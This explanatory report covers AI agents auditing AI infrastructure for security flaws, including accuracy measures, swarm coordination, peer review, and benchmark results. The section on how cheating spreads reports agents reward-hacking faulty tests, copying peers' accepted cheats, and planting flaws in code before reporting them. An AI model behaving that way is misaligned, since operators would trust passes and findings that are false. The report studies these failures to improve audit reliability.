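# How reliably AI agents find security flaws in AI software

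## What AI code auditing is and how its accuracy is measured

AI code auditing uses language models to search a program's source code for security flaws. The model works as an agent, which means it carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line. It reports each place where the code looks unsafe. Operators can also run many agents in parallel on one goal, as a swarm. Each report starts as a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. It becomes a confirmed flaw if a person or firm judges it real or a test shows that it is, and a false positive if it turns out not to be a security flaw.

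AI labs have a particular interest in AI code auditing because their products run on AI infrastructure, the reusable software for training, serving and connecting models. This includes training frameworks, inference servers (programs that run a model and answer requests to it) and agent frameworks. How far a lab can rely on an audit of this software depends mostly on how many of the reported flaws are real and how many flaws the audit misses. Counting the missed flaws is much harder than counting the real ones among those reported.

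### Flaws in the software and misbehaviour by the model

The CVE Program assigns public identifiers, called CVEs, to disclosed software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. An attacker who exploits one can read, change or stop something that the system's owners meant to protect.

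In an AI system, a security flaw is a weakness in the software around the model. For example, a chat service has a security flaw if its code lets one customer open another customer's conversations, and a programmer can fix that code. A model that answers a request its developer forbade has misbehaved, but there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction in its policy on CVEs, which excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), hallucinations and policy bypasses.

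The chip and software maker NVIDIA argues for this boundary most fully, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It says a CVE for a model would make sense only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and the problem was specific to that model. Jailbreaks and training data leaks don't meet the second condition because they affect models as a class. NVIDIA allows one exception, for training data that an attacker has poisoned to plant a repeatable backdoor in a particular set of weights.

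*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a broader sense of "flaw" so that people can also report bias and untrustworthy behaviour through an orderly channel. It also points out that a problem with a model has to meet a standard of statistical validity, which matters a good deal for measuring audits. A programmer can often settle a dispute about a code flaw with a reproducer, a self-contained test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code, but misbehaviour by a model is more often a question of how frequently it happens.

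Prompt injection, where an attacker's text takes control of someone else's agent, is a borderline case. OpenAI (2026) pays for such reports under a safety bounty separate from its security bounty, and requires the attack to work at least half the time. Google's October 2025 AI bounty excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But if a bug lets an agent framework run a command without the required approval, that bug is an ordinary security flaw, regardless of what text triggered it.

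### What the flaws look like

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best available source on flaws in AI infrastructure. Its dataset contains 688 GitHub repositories, more than half of them for agent orchestration, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. Much of the code is new, with 124 projects from 2023, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026.

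For the flaws themselves, Dong and colleagues gathered 597 records from advisory databases, vendors' write-ups and the bug-bounty platform huntr, going back to January 2024. After they merged records of the same flaw, 251 disclosed vulnerabilities in 18 projects remained, 232 of them with public details of what triggers the flaw. Four patterns stood out because they recurred across projects:

- 16 flaws, in 4 projects, let a client exhaust a serving interface, so that the server runs short of memory or computing time and stops answering other users.
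- 13 flaws, also in 4 projects, let a caller get past access controls.
- 11 flaws, in 7 projects, made the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. The name for this is server-side request forgery, and it is dangerous because a server can often reach internal machines that an outsider cannot.
- 9 flaws, in 5 projects, came from unsafe loading of model files. Some file formats can carry instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file.

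These patterns account for 49 of the 232 flaws, about a fifth, so they show which problems tend to recur but don't cover everything that goes wrong. The concentration in 18 projects also needs careful interpretation, because disclosures are more common where researchers look, and a repository without any may simply have had no reviewer.

A flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a popular framework for adapting models to new tasks, is an example of the loading problem. The software let a user choose the location of an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and then opened the file without a safety check, so an attacker who controlled the file could run code on the machine. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in ms-swift, another training framework. There, the chosen path reached the loading step through a separate command, so a search for matching code would probably have missed it. A similar flaw in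 vLLM, a widely used inference server, depended on how the server was configured. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a safety check written as an assertion, which Python skips in its optimised mode. A server in that mode could run an attacker's code from a malicious model file until version 0.22.0 fixed the problem.

None of this is technically unusual, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) says the same of AI software in general. The consequences can still be severe. An intruder on an inference server may use up expensive computing time, steal or corrupt models, or in some cases take over the host.

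### Three ways to search code

A rule-based static analyser reads code without running it and lists every place that matches a predefined pattern, such as user input that reaches a database query unchecked. A fuzzer runs the program on a very large number of generated inputs and records those that make it crash or misbehave. An AI agent reads some of the code, chooses a tool or a test, and uses the result to choose its next step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the difference between an agent and a bare language model, which answers a prompt once.

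The methods overlap in practice because an agent can use static analysers and fuzzers as tools. It also has some ability to compare code with its purpose. A plain fuzzer misses a bypassed access control because nothing crashes, and a static analyser needs a rule for the specific permission the code should have checked. An agent can read the surrounding code and documentation and report that a check is missing. However, it also introduces a new kind of error, because a language model can describe a path through the code that does not exist.

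### From candidate to patch

In early 2026 the security company AISLE ran its own AI system over the code of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents. The system flagged a possible flaw in the extension that takes voice calls. The extension had a list of permitted callers, but the code that compared callers with the list let anonymous ones through, giving them access to the agent and its tools. AISLE reported the problem, a public advisory followed with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and the project patched the code. This account comes from *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, a post by Fort, the company's co-founder. Fort credits AISLE with 15 of the 73 advisories OpenClaw had at that point, all 15 patched, but does not name the model or describe how anyone checked the possible flaws before AISLE reported them.

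Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes that missing step for a bug Claude found in the Firefox browser, which is not AI infrastructure. One researcher reproduced the bug in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues then confirmed it. The team filed it with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a proposed patch that Claude wrote and the team checked. Meanwhile, Claude had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser.

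Anthropic chose memory corruption for an earlier search because it is relatively easy to detect through a crash or a tool that watches for memory errors. A logic error, such as the OpenClaw flaw, leaves the program running, and confirming it requires knowing who was supposed to have access.

Once a flaw is confirmed, the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix, a process called coordinated disclosure. According to Help Net Security (2026), new flaws usually stay private for about 90 days. The flaw may then receive a CVE identifier. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign CVEs themselves. The conditions in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* include reproducible evidence, human validation, a search for duplicates (reports of an already reported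 or known flaw) and notice to the supplier before publication.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software, most of which is general-purpose code rather than AI infrastructure. The totals below are as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Who acts or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models |
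| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 | The same firms |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The 3,225 direct reports skipped the firms' review and may contain false positives, so the rows are not successive stages of a single process. Five of every six candidates had received no outside review, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The patched share should rise, since patches take time.

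Disclosure can also stall. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. They could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so they obtained CVEs through another organisation, VulnCheck. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. A CVE therefore shows that someone authorised to assign it accepted the flaw, but not that the flaw has been fixed.

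### Precision and recall

The standard measures of an audit's accuracy are precision, the share of checked candidates that are real, and recall, the share of the flaws present that the audit finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real candidates}}{\text{checked candidates}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{distinct flaws found}}{\text{flaws present}}$$

The false discovery rate is one minus precision, the share of checked candidates that are not real.

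Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. An audit produces 80 candidates, somebody checks them all, and 40 turn out to be real and distinct. Precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the false discovery rate is also 50%. Recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the audit missed the other 60 flaws.

Recall counts each distinct flaw only once. If several agents had reported the same flaws, so that the 40 real candidates described only 25 different ones, half the candidates would still be real but recall would drop to 25%. High precision also doesn't imply high recall. If an audit reported only the ten candidates judged most likely to be real, and nine of them were, its precision would be 90% and its recall 9%.

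Precision is the easier of the two to measure because a checker needs only the audit's reports, or a random sample of them, and doesn't have to know about the flaws the audit missed. A sample that isn't random can mislead. The firms in Anthropic's programme confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises findings of high and critical severity, so the figure may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm had reviewed.

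Precision also depends on what the checker counts as real. Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model, its statement of who the attacker is, what they control and which boundary they must not cross. For example, *InferD* (2026) notes that the documentation for Ray, a framework for running AI workloads on many machines, describes the cluster dashboard as having no login by design, on the assumption that a firewall protects it. An agent that reports the missing login has described the code correctly. A checker who applies Ray's threat model would reject the report, while one who considers careless operators might accept it, so the two could compute different precisions from the same reports. *InferD* supports the second checker's concern by citing a study of 320,102 publicly reachable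 language-model services that found a widespread lack of authentication.

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the flaws in the code. No such list exists for real software, because nobody can tell how many flaws every reviewer has missed. Researchers therefore use substitutes. They can plant flaws, test on an old version whose flaws have since become public, or pool the findings of several tools, as Dong and colleagues did when they tested their own detection system.

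A pooled list tends to overstate the recall of the tools that contribute to it. In the example above, suppose a second tool finds 20 of the 60 flaws that the first one missed. The pool then holds 60 flaws, and the first tool's measured recall is 40 out of 60, or 67%, although its true recall is still 40%. Repeated runs raise the same problem because, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, AI models do not always find the same flaws in the same code. If a second run finds new flaws, the list grows and the first run's measured recall falls, even though the code and model are unchanged.

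## How swarms divide the search, and what coordination adds

Operators run agents in swarms mainly because a single agent covers so little of a large program. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes using Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own code repositories. It estimates that one session can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository before the model's working memory fills up and earlier findings may drop out. Repeating the search helps, since one run of the company's first audit tool found only about half the bugs that several runs would catch, according to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). But dozens of agents with identical instructions would reread much of the same code, so a swarm needs a way to divide the work.

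### Assigned work and chosen work

In a staged pipeline, a controlling program gives each agent a narrow task. In Cloudflare's pipeline, agents first read the repository and describe its parts, its entry points and the boundaries an attacker might try to cross. The pipeline uses this description to build a queue of tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one area of the code. About fifty hunting agents work through the queue at a time. A separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, then tries to disprove each candidate flaw. Later stages merge candidates with the same cause, check whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw, and send agents back to areas that the first pass covered thinly. This return pass counteracts the models' tendency to drift toward kinds of attack that have already worked. Cloudflare says that narrow tasks produced better findings than a general instruction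 to look for flaws, but gives no figures for the difference.

The alternative is to let agents choose their own work and record it where the others can see it. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how the Ethereum Foundation does this with the code that runs the Ethereum blockchain network. Many agents work on one target and coordinate through the repository, with no central process. Each agent writes down what it is taking on, does the work and commits the result. Some agents propose specific ways the code might fail, and others try to build a reproducer for one of those proposals. Others read the accepted and rejected candidates and write the next batch of proposals. These stages are much the same as Cloudflare's, whose write-up Baxevanis credits as an influence. The main difference is that the Foundation's agents choose their own tasks. A person still decides which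 candidates are real, which are duplicates and what to disclose.

Baxevanis took the repository method from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by letting an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent faced bugs in a different subset.

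Auditing is usually more like running hundreds of separate tests. An agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't hold up an agent reading another, so the search is fairly easy to divide even if the agents never communicate. It is therefore not obvious that a forum or a shared repository would add much.

### Anthropic's 45-agent experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum, and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The paper does not name the projects, so it is unclear whether any was AI infrastructure. The agents reviewed one another's candidate vulnerabilities, and a separate arbiter agent then decided whether each was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that had no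 contact with one another and assigned each a different section of the projects' core code.

The swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. The independent Mythos Preview agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. Twelve vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. A swarm of agents running Opus 4.8, another Claude model, found 41.

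A reader who compares 266 with 21 might conclude that coordination makes agents twelve times more productive. Most of that difference has other causes. The swarm used about four times as many tokens, and the cost per find was

$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000}{266} \approx 101{,}500 \text{ tokens} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{6{,}500{,}000}{21} \approx 309{,}500 \text{ tokens,}$$

which is a threefold advantage for the swarm. The swarm could also search anywhere in the 15 projects, and roughly half of its finds lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods cost about the same per find.

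A rough calculation gives a sense of how much is left for coordination to explain. The swarm found vulnerabilities at a nearly constant rate, so it would have had about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, and about 32 of those would have been in the core code if the half-and-half split held throughout. The independent agents found 21 there. The headline ratio therefore breaks down as

$$\frac{266}{21} \approx 12.7 \approx \underbrace{4.2}_{\text{more tokens}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{more code}} \times \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{remainder}}$$

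The true remainder might be somewhat larger, because the swarm used some of its tokens outside the core code. But it is based on a count of 21, and if the finds are independent of each other, chance alone could have put that count anywhere from about 13 to 32. The experiment is consistent with a modest benefit from coordination or none.

The vulnerabilities found outside the core directories still have value, and an operator who assigned every task in advance would have missed them. Anthropic doesn't say how serious they were or what that code did. It says the swarm could search wherever it expected to find vulnerabilities most easily. This is an efficient way to raise the total, but it doesn't assure a lab that agents examined the code it cares about most. Despite its larger budget, the swarm missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. The two searches complemented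 each other, and the size of their overlap could be used to estimate how many flaws both missed.

All the swarm's totals depend on the arbiter's judgement. Anthropic reports no check of the 266 findings by a person, an outside firm or a reproducer, and it doesn't say who judged the independent agents' 21 findings. The 266 are therefore candidates that an AI system accepted, and the share that are real flaws is unknown. If the arbiter accepted false ones, the swarm used more than 101,500 tokens per real flaw.

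The choice of model seems to matter a great deal, however the agents are organized. With the same forum and peer review, the total was 266 for Mythos Preview and 41 for Opus 4.8, a ratio of more than six before adjusting for tokens.

### When sharing work helps

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also reads Anthropic's result as a rough tie once token use is taken into account. Anderson's explanation is that an agent can find a flaw alone if the flaw sits within the piece of code it scans. Coordination might help more with attacks that combine several weaknesses, for example when one agent asks another to check its section for a specific kind of flaw.

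*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* contains a simple mathematical model that supports this. In that paper, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) consider a task with $m$ steps, where agent $i$ needs time $X_{ij}$ for step $j$ and any agent can carry on from a step that another has finished. For $k$ agents, the time to complete the task is

$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_{i \le k} \sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij} \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i \le k} X_{ij}$$

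Suppose finding a flaw takes two steps. One agent would need one hour for the first and nine for the second, while another would need eight and two. Working alone, each finishes in ten hours. If they share progress, they finish in three, because each step takes only as long as the faster agent needs. Sharing saves no time when there is only one step, and a flaw confined to one function is close to that case.

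Coordination can help a lot when a task has many steps. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had a solve rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 33 independent agents to match the team. They also found that coordination helps only if each agent has enough computing time to explore on its own and the agents can reliably tell whether a partial result is an improvement. Teams with small computing budgets did worse than independent agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback on partial results is patchy, communicating pairs solved 60.7% of tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The trial was small, so the gap means little, but there was no sign of a benefit from communicating.

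Audits probably meet the second condition for flaws that crash the program but meet it less often for logic errors, where agents that share a suspicion may all pursue the same mistaken idea.

In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) tested coordination on 20 small programs that they built with one deliberate flaw each. They ran five arrangements of agents on every program, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total. A run counted as a success if the agents named the right kind of flaw and an automatic checker that used no language model confirmed their demonstration of it.

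| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Planner with a second, parallel branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner that picks one claim to test | 36.7% | $0.115 |

Voting and central planning did worse than a single agent, probably because they discarded too many suspicions. The single agent worked through its whole list, while the planner tested only its top choice and the voters tested at most two. A vote can easily eliminate a flaw that only one agent noticed, and finding such flaws is a large part of the reason to run several agents. The problem is more with these particular designs than with coordination in general.

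The programs were also only 15 to 44 lines long, so the agents had almost no search to divide. When the source code was available, as it is in an audit, three independent agents' lead over one shrank to 6.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval that reaches down to zero.

In tasks outside security, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as agents that worked under a central coordinator or exchanged work as peers. Both forms of coordination reduced some kinds of error that independent copies left unchanged, so the extra tokens improved accuracy somewhat.

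### Whether agents from one model can review one another

Peer review in a swarm is only worth its cost if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves a false candidate with probability $p$, and that the correlation between two reviewers' errors is $\rho$. The chance that both approve it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 20% and the errors are independent, two reviewers together let through 4% of false candidates. They let through 20%, the same as one reviewer, if their errors are perfectly correlated.

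Nobody has published this correlation for agents that review security findings, but Anthropic has found that agents from one model can make very similar choices. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked each member of a swarm to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. These examples involve names and projects, so they don't measure how often two agents misread the same function, but they make it unsafe to count 45 approvals from one model as 45 independent opinions.

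One remedy is to use a different model. Cloudflare uses one model to find candidate bugs and another to judge them, and reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target. But models from different developers also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

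Forecasting is very different from code review, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the same correlations may not apply here. If they do, two AI reviewers in the example above would let through about 16% of false candidates, and two people with the same individual error rate would let through 6% to 9%. A second model would help, but much less than if the two models' errors were independent.

Discussion among the reviewers can also lead a group to overlook the one member that has the decisive evidence. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts available to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts available only to individual agents showed which one was right. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other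 models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could reason from the evidence, but the groups often failed to combine it or give it enough weight.

An audit can easily produce the same situation. Three agents may have read a function that looks dangerous, while a fourth has read the configuration file that keeps outsiders from reaching it. If the fourth agent doesn't share this, or the others ignore it, the group approves a false positive. The group rejects a real flaw in the same way when most agents have read code that looks safe and only one has seen evidence of the flaw.

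Telling agents to trust each other more would create a different weakness. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models, a smaller Claude line, fell to 62%. Anthropic concludes that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. A reviewer needs a reason to believe a particular report, and a reproducer provides one that doesn't depend on who wrote the report.

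### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up bad methods. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a fault in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to treat the tests specially in any way, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

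When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a line to the label saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

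Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three further rounds on the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% without warnings from honest agents, but reached only 12% with them. Early warnings worked much better. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

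Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, not a security audit, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the 256-agent networks. The size of the effect in a real audit is therefore unknown.

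The mechanism is still a concern for any swarm whose members approve one another's findings. Cloudflare has seen agents edit a program's source code so that their own attack works and then report the flaw they created. If a peer reviewer approved such a report on a shared forum, other agents might use it as a model for their own. Errors would then multiply, and many similar approved reports could look like corroboration. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. An equivalent for an audit would be to run every reproducer on a clean copy of the code before any verdict appears on the forum.

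Choosing a model that doesn't cheat is not a reliable safeguard, because how models rank depends on the type of cheat and on how much pressure there is to pass. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models the work of other agents that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. GPT-5.5 copied it in under 1% at first. When its first attempt failed and it received feedback from the tests, however, it went on to cheat in roughly 15% to 25% of cases.

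Hu and colleagues also tested separate AI verifiers that accepted or rejected each submission. The verifiers blocked most of the cheats, but most verifiers became more lenient when they could see that a submission had passed the automatic test. This is a good reason to hide earlier verdicts from anyone who reviews a candidate. Even the verifiers that let through few or no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. In an audit, a verifier like that would discard real flaws, and the operator would not see them.

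## Tests on AI infrastructure itself

Anthropic's published totals come mostly from general-purpose code, and the company did not name the projects that the agents searched in its swarm experiment. Dong and colleagues ran the fullest accuracy test for AI infrastructure on InfraScope, the detection system they built alongside their survey of disclosed flaws. About three quarters of InfraScope's candidate flaws were real, but it found only about a third of the flaws on the researchers' list.

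### The InfraScope benchmark

InfraScope starts from a public flaw, which Dong and colleagues call the reference, and looks for variants of it, flaws in other code that work the same way. One agent summarises how the reference works and sorts the target's files into modules by function. Another inspects the files, starting with modules that do the same job as the one that contained the reference. A verification agent then checks each candidate against the code and, if it can set up the software safely, tries to write code that reproduces the flaw in an isolated container.

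The benchmark used eight references and 20 target repositories. Ten of the targets are frameworks for agents and document retrieval, such as AutoGPT, LangChain and Dify. The other ten are mostly for training and running models, such as NVIDIA's NeMo and Megatron-LM. They range from 13,000 to almost 600,000 lines of code. For each reference, InfraScope searched only the targets most similar to the repository the reference came from.

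All eight references involve injected commands, code or queries, server-side request forgery, or unsafe handling of files and templates. Dong and colleagues chose these kinds of flaws because they are common and can be tested in a sandbox. The benchmark omits flaws that let attackers exhaust serving interfaces or bypass access controls, the two most frequent recurring patterns in their survey. A lab mainly worried about one customer reaching another's data therefore can't use it to judge how reliably agents find such flaws.

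Dong and colleagues ran two other tools for comparison. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the type of each reference flaw and the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. Vulnhalla, from the security company CyberArk, runs the static analyser CodeQL and uses a language model to filter the results. The researchers then pooled the candidates from all the tools, removed duplicates and labelled each one themselves.

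| Tool | Real | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 77% | 35% | 52 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 39% | 36% | 384 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 38% | 14% | 15 |

The Claude Code baseline in the second row almost certainly ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025, rather than on a Claude model. Claude Code is a harness, a program that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and it can run on models from other developers. Dong and colleagues state that they used DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout the evaluation. They also name it as the model behind Claude Code in InfraScope's verification stage, though they don't separately name the baseline's model.

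The table compares three ways of directing one fairly weak model. Compared with Claude Code, InfraScope doubled precision and used about a seventh of the tokens, but found one fewer real flaw. Part of the precision gain probably comes from InfraScope's verification agent, since the description of the Claude Code baseline mentions no comparable step. A stronger model might well improve all three results, given how much the choice of model mattered in Anthropic's swarm experiment.

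#### How firm the precision figure is

InfraScope's precision rests on only 31 candidates. The usual way to put a range on a share $\hat p$ from a small sample of $n$ is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 24/31 is 60% to 89%. The same calculation gives 28% to 51% for Claude Code, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

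The real uncertainty is wider, because the formula treats the 31 verdicts as independent. Dong and colleagues linked the 24 real findings to the references, sometimes one finding to several, and 12 of the 32 links are to the unsafe adapter loading in LLaMA-Factory. Someone who disagreed about who controls model files could overturn several of those verdicts at once.

InfraScope's results also have little outside confirmation. Dong and colleagues counted a candidate as real if they judged it a potential vulnerability. By the time they published, maintainers had acknowledged 11 findings and four findings had CVEs, but those counts include a separate case study on the OpenClaw agent framework. Maintainers had therefore acknowledged at most 11 of the 31 benchmark candidates, or 35%. The rest may have been waiting for a reply, so the acknowledged share is a lower bound on precision.

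#### What the recall figure is relative to

The recall column uses a pool of 69 candidates that the researchers labelled real. Like any pooled list, the pool probably overstates recall. It also includes only flaws that resemble one of the eight references.

The three tools found at most 59 distinct real flaws between them, so at least ten of the 69 in the pool came from somewhere else. Dong and colleagues don't explain this. The extra flaws might come from the longer InfraScope runs they describe when discussing its misses, but that is a guess. The discrepancy matters little for the comparison, since a pool of 59 would put recall at 41% for InfraScope, 42% for Claude Code and 17% for Vulnhalla.

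The pool holds 62 false candidates, exactly the sum of the three tools' false positives, which implies that no two tools made the same false report. This is a little surprising, because the tools apparently shared a model and models often share errors in other tasks. It suggests that a second tool with a different method could be a useful check on the first, although the sample is small and the paper doesn't give the number of real flaws that more than one tool found.

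Dong and colleagues also report an accuracy of 60% for InfraScope, 43% for Vulnhalla and 37% for Claude Code. This measure is not a useful way to compare the tools, because it gives a tool credit for every false candidate that only its competitors reported. A tool that reported nothing would score 62 out of 131, or 47%, which is higher than both Vulnhalla and Claude Code.

### Intended features that look like flaws

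In most of InfraScope's seven false positives, the verification agent had shown that the suspicious operation could run, but InfraScope wrongly treated it as harmful. For example, IsaacSim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, has a notebook that executes whatever code the user types into it, and InfraScope reported this as a flaw. But the notebook's users normally already have permission to run code there, so they gain no new access. Another false positive concerned ms-agent, an agent framework that advertises code execution as one of its functions.

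In other cases, whether a flaw was real depended on who chooses the file. InfraScope reported that Model-Optimizer, an NVIDIA tool for compressing models, loads checkpoints (saved copies of a model's state) in an unsafe way. Dong and colleagues rejected this candidate because the person who operates the software picks the checkpoints. LLaMA-Factory has much the same dangerous step, but a user of its web interface can choose the file, so the flaw is a real vulnerability and has a CVE. InfraScope also found real loading flaws in BentoML, a serving framework, and Megatron-Bridge, a tool for converting models between formats. In both, it also reported false ones, where the data came from the operator or from an internal service.

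A reproducer is weaker evidence of a flaw in AI infrastructure than in a web shop. In a web shop, code that runs a stranger's commands is nearly always a flaw, so a reproducer is mostly enough to confirm one. AI infrastructure often exists to run code that a user or a model has written and to load large files from elsewhere, so a reproducer may only show the software working as intended. To show that an attacker has crossed a boundary, the test must also start from a position that a real attacker could hold.

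By its own count, OpenClaw had 109 reports marked critical on GitHub, of which it published 14 and closed 95 (87%) as invalid. Its examples of invalid reports include complaints that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, and that an optional mode is dangerous, although the mode is labelled that way. The count doesn't separate reports written with AI from the rest, so 87% is not the false discovery rate of any AI tool.

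OpenClaw responded by documenting its trust model and expected behaviour, which maintainers can cite when they close a report. An agent could read the same document before it starts looking for flaws. But where the boundary should lie is partly a matter of taste. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers say that users complained when they tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, and that loosening them risked security incidents.

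Models also differ on where these boundaries lie. *You are the Blackboard* (Traxler, 2025) describes two weeks of testing open-source software that cloud providers use. A static analyser produced dozens or hundreds of leads per project, and Traxler asked Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether an attacker could influence the flagged lines. Both traced the source of the input fairly well. But Gemini dismissed one lead because the executed code came from a configuration file, while Claude nearly always found some remaining risk. Traxler argued with both and found some new issues, but not the exploit that the contest required. This is one person's experience with models that are now old, but the two models gave different answers on the same point that produced InfraScope's false positives.

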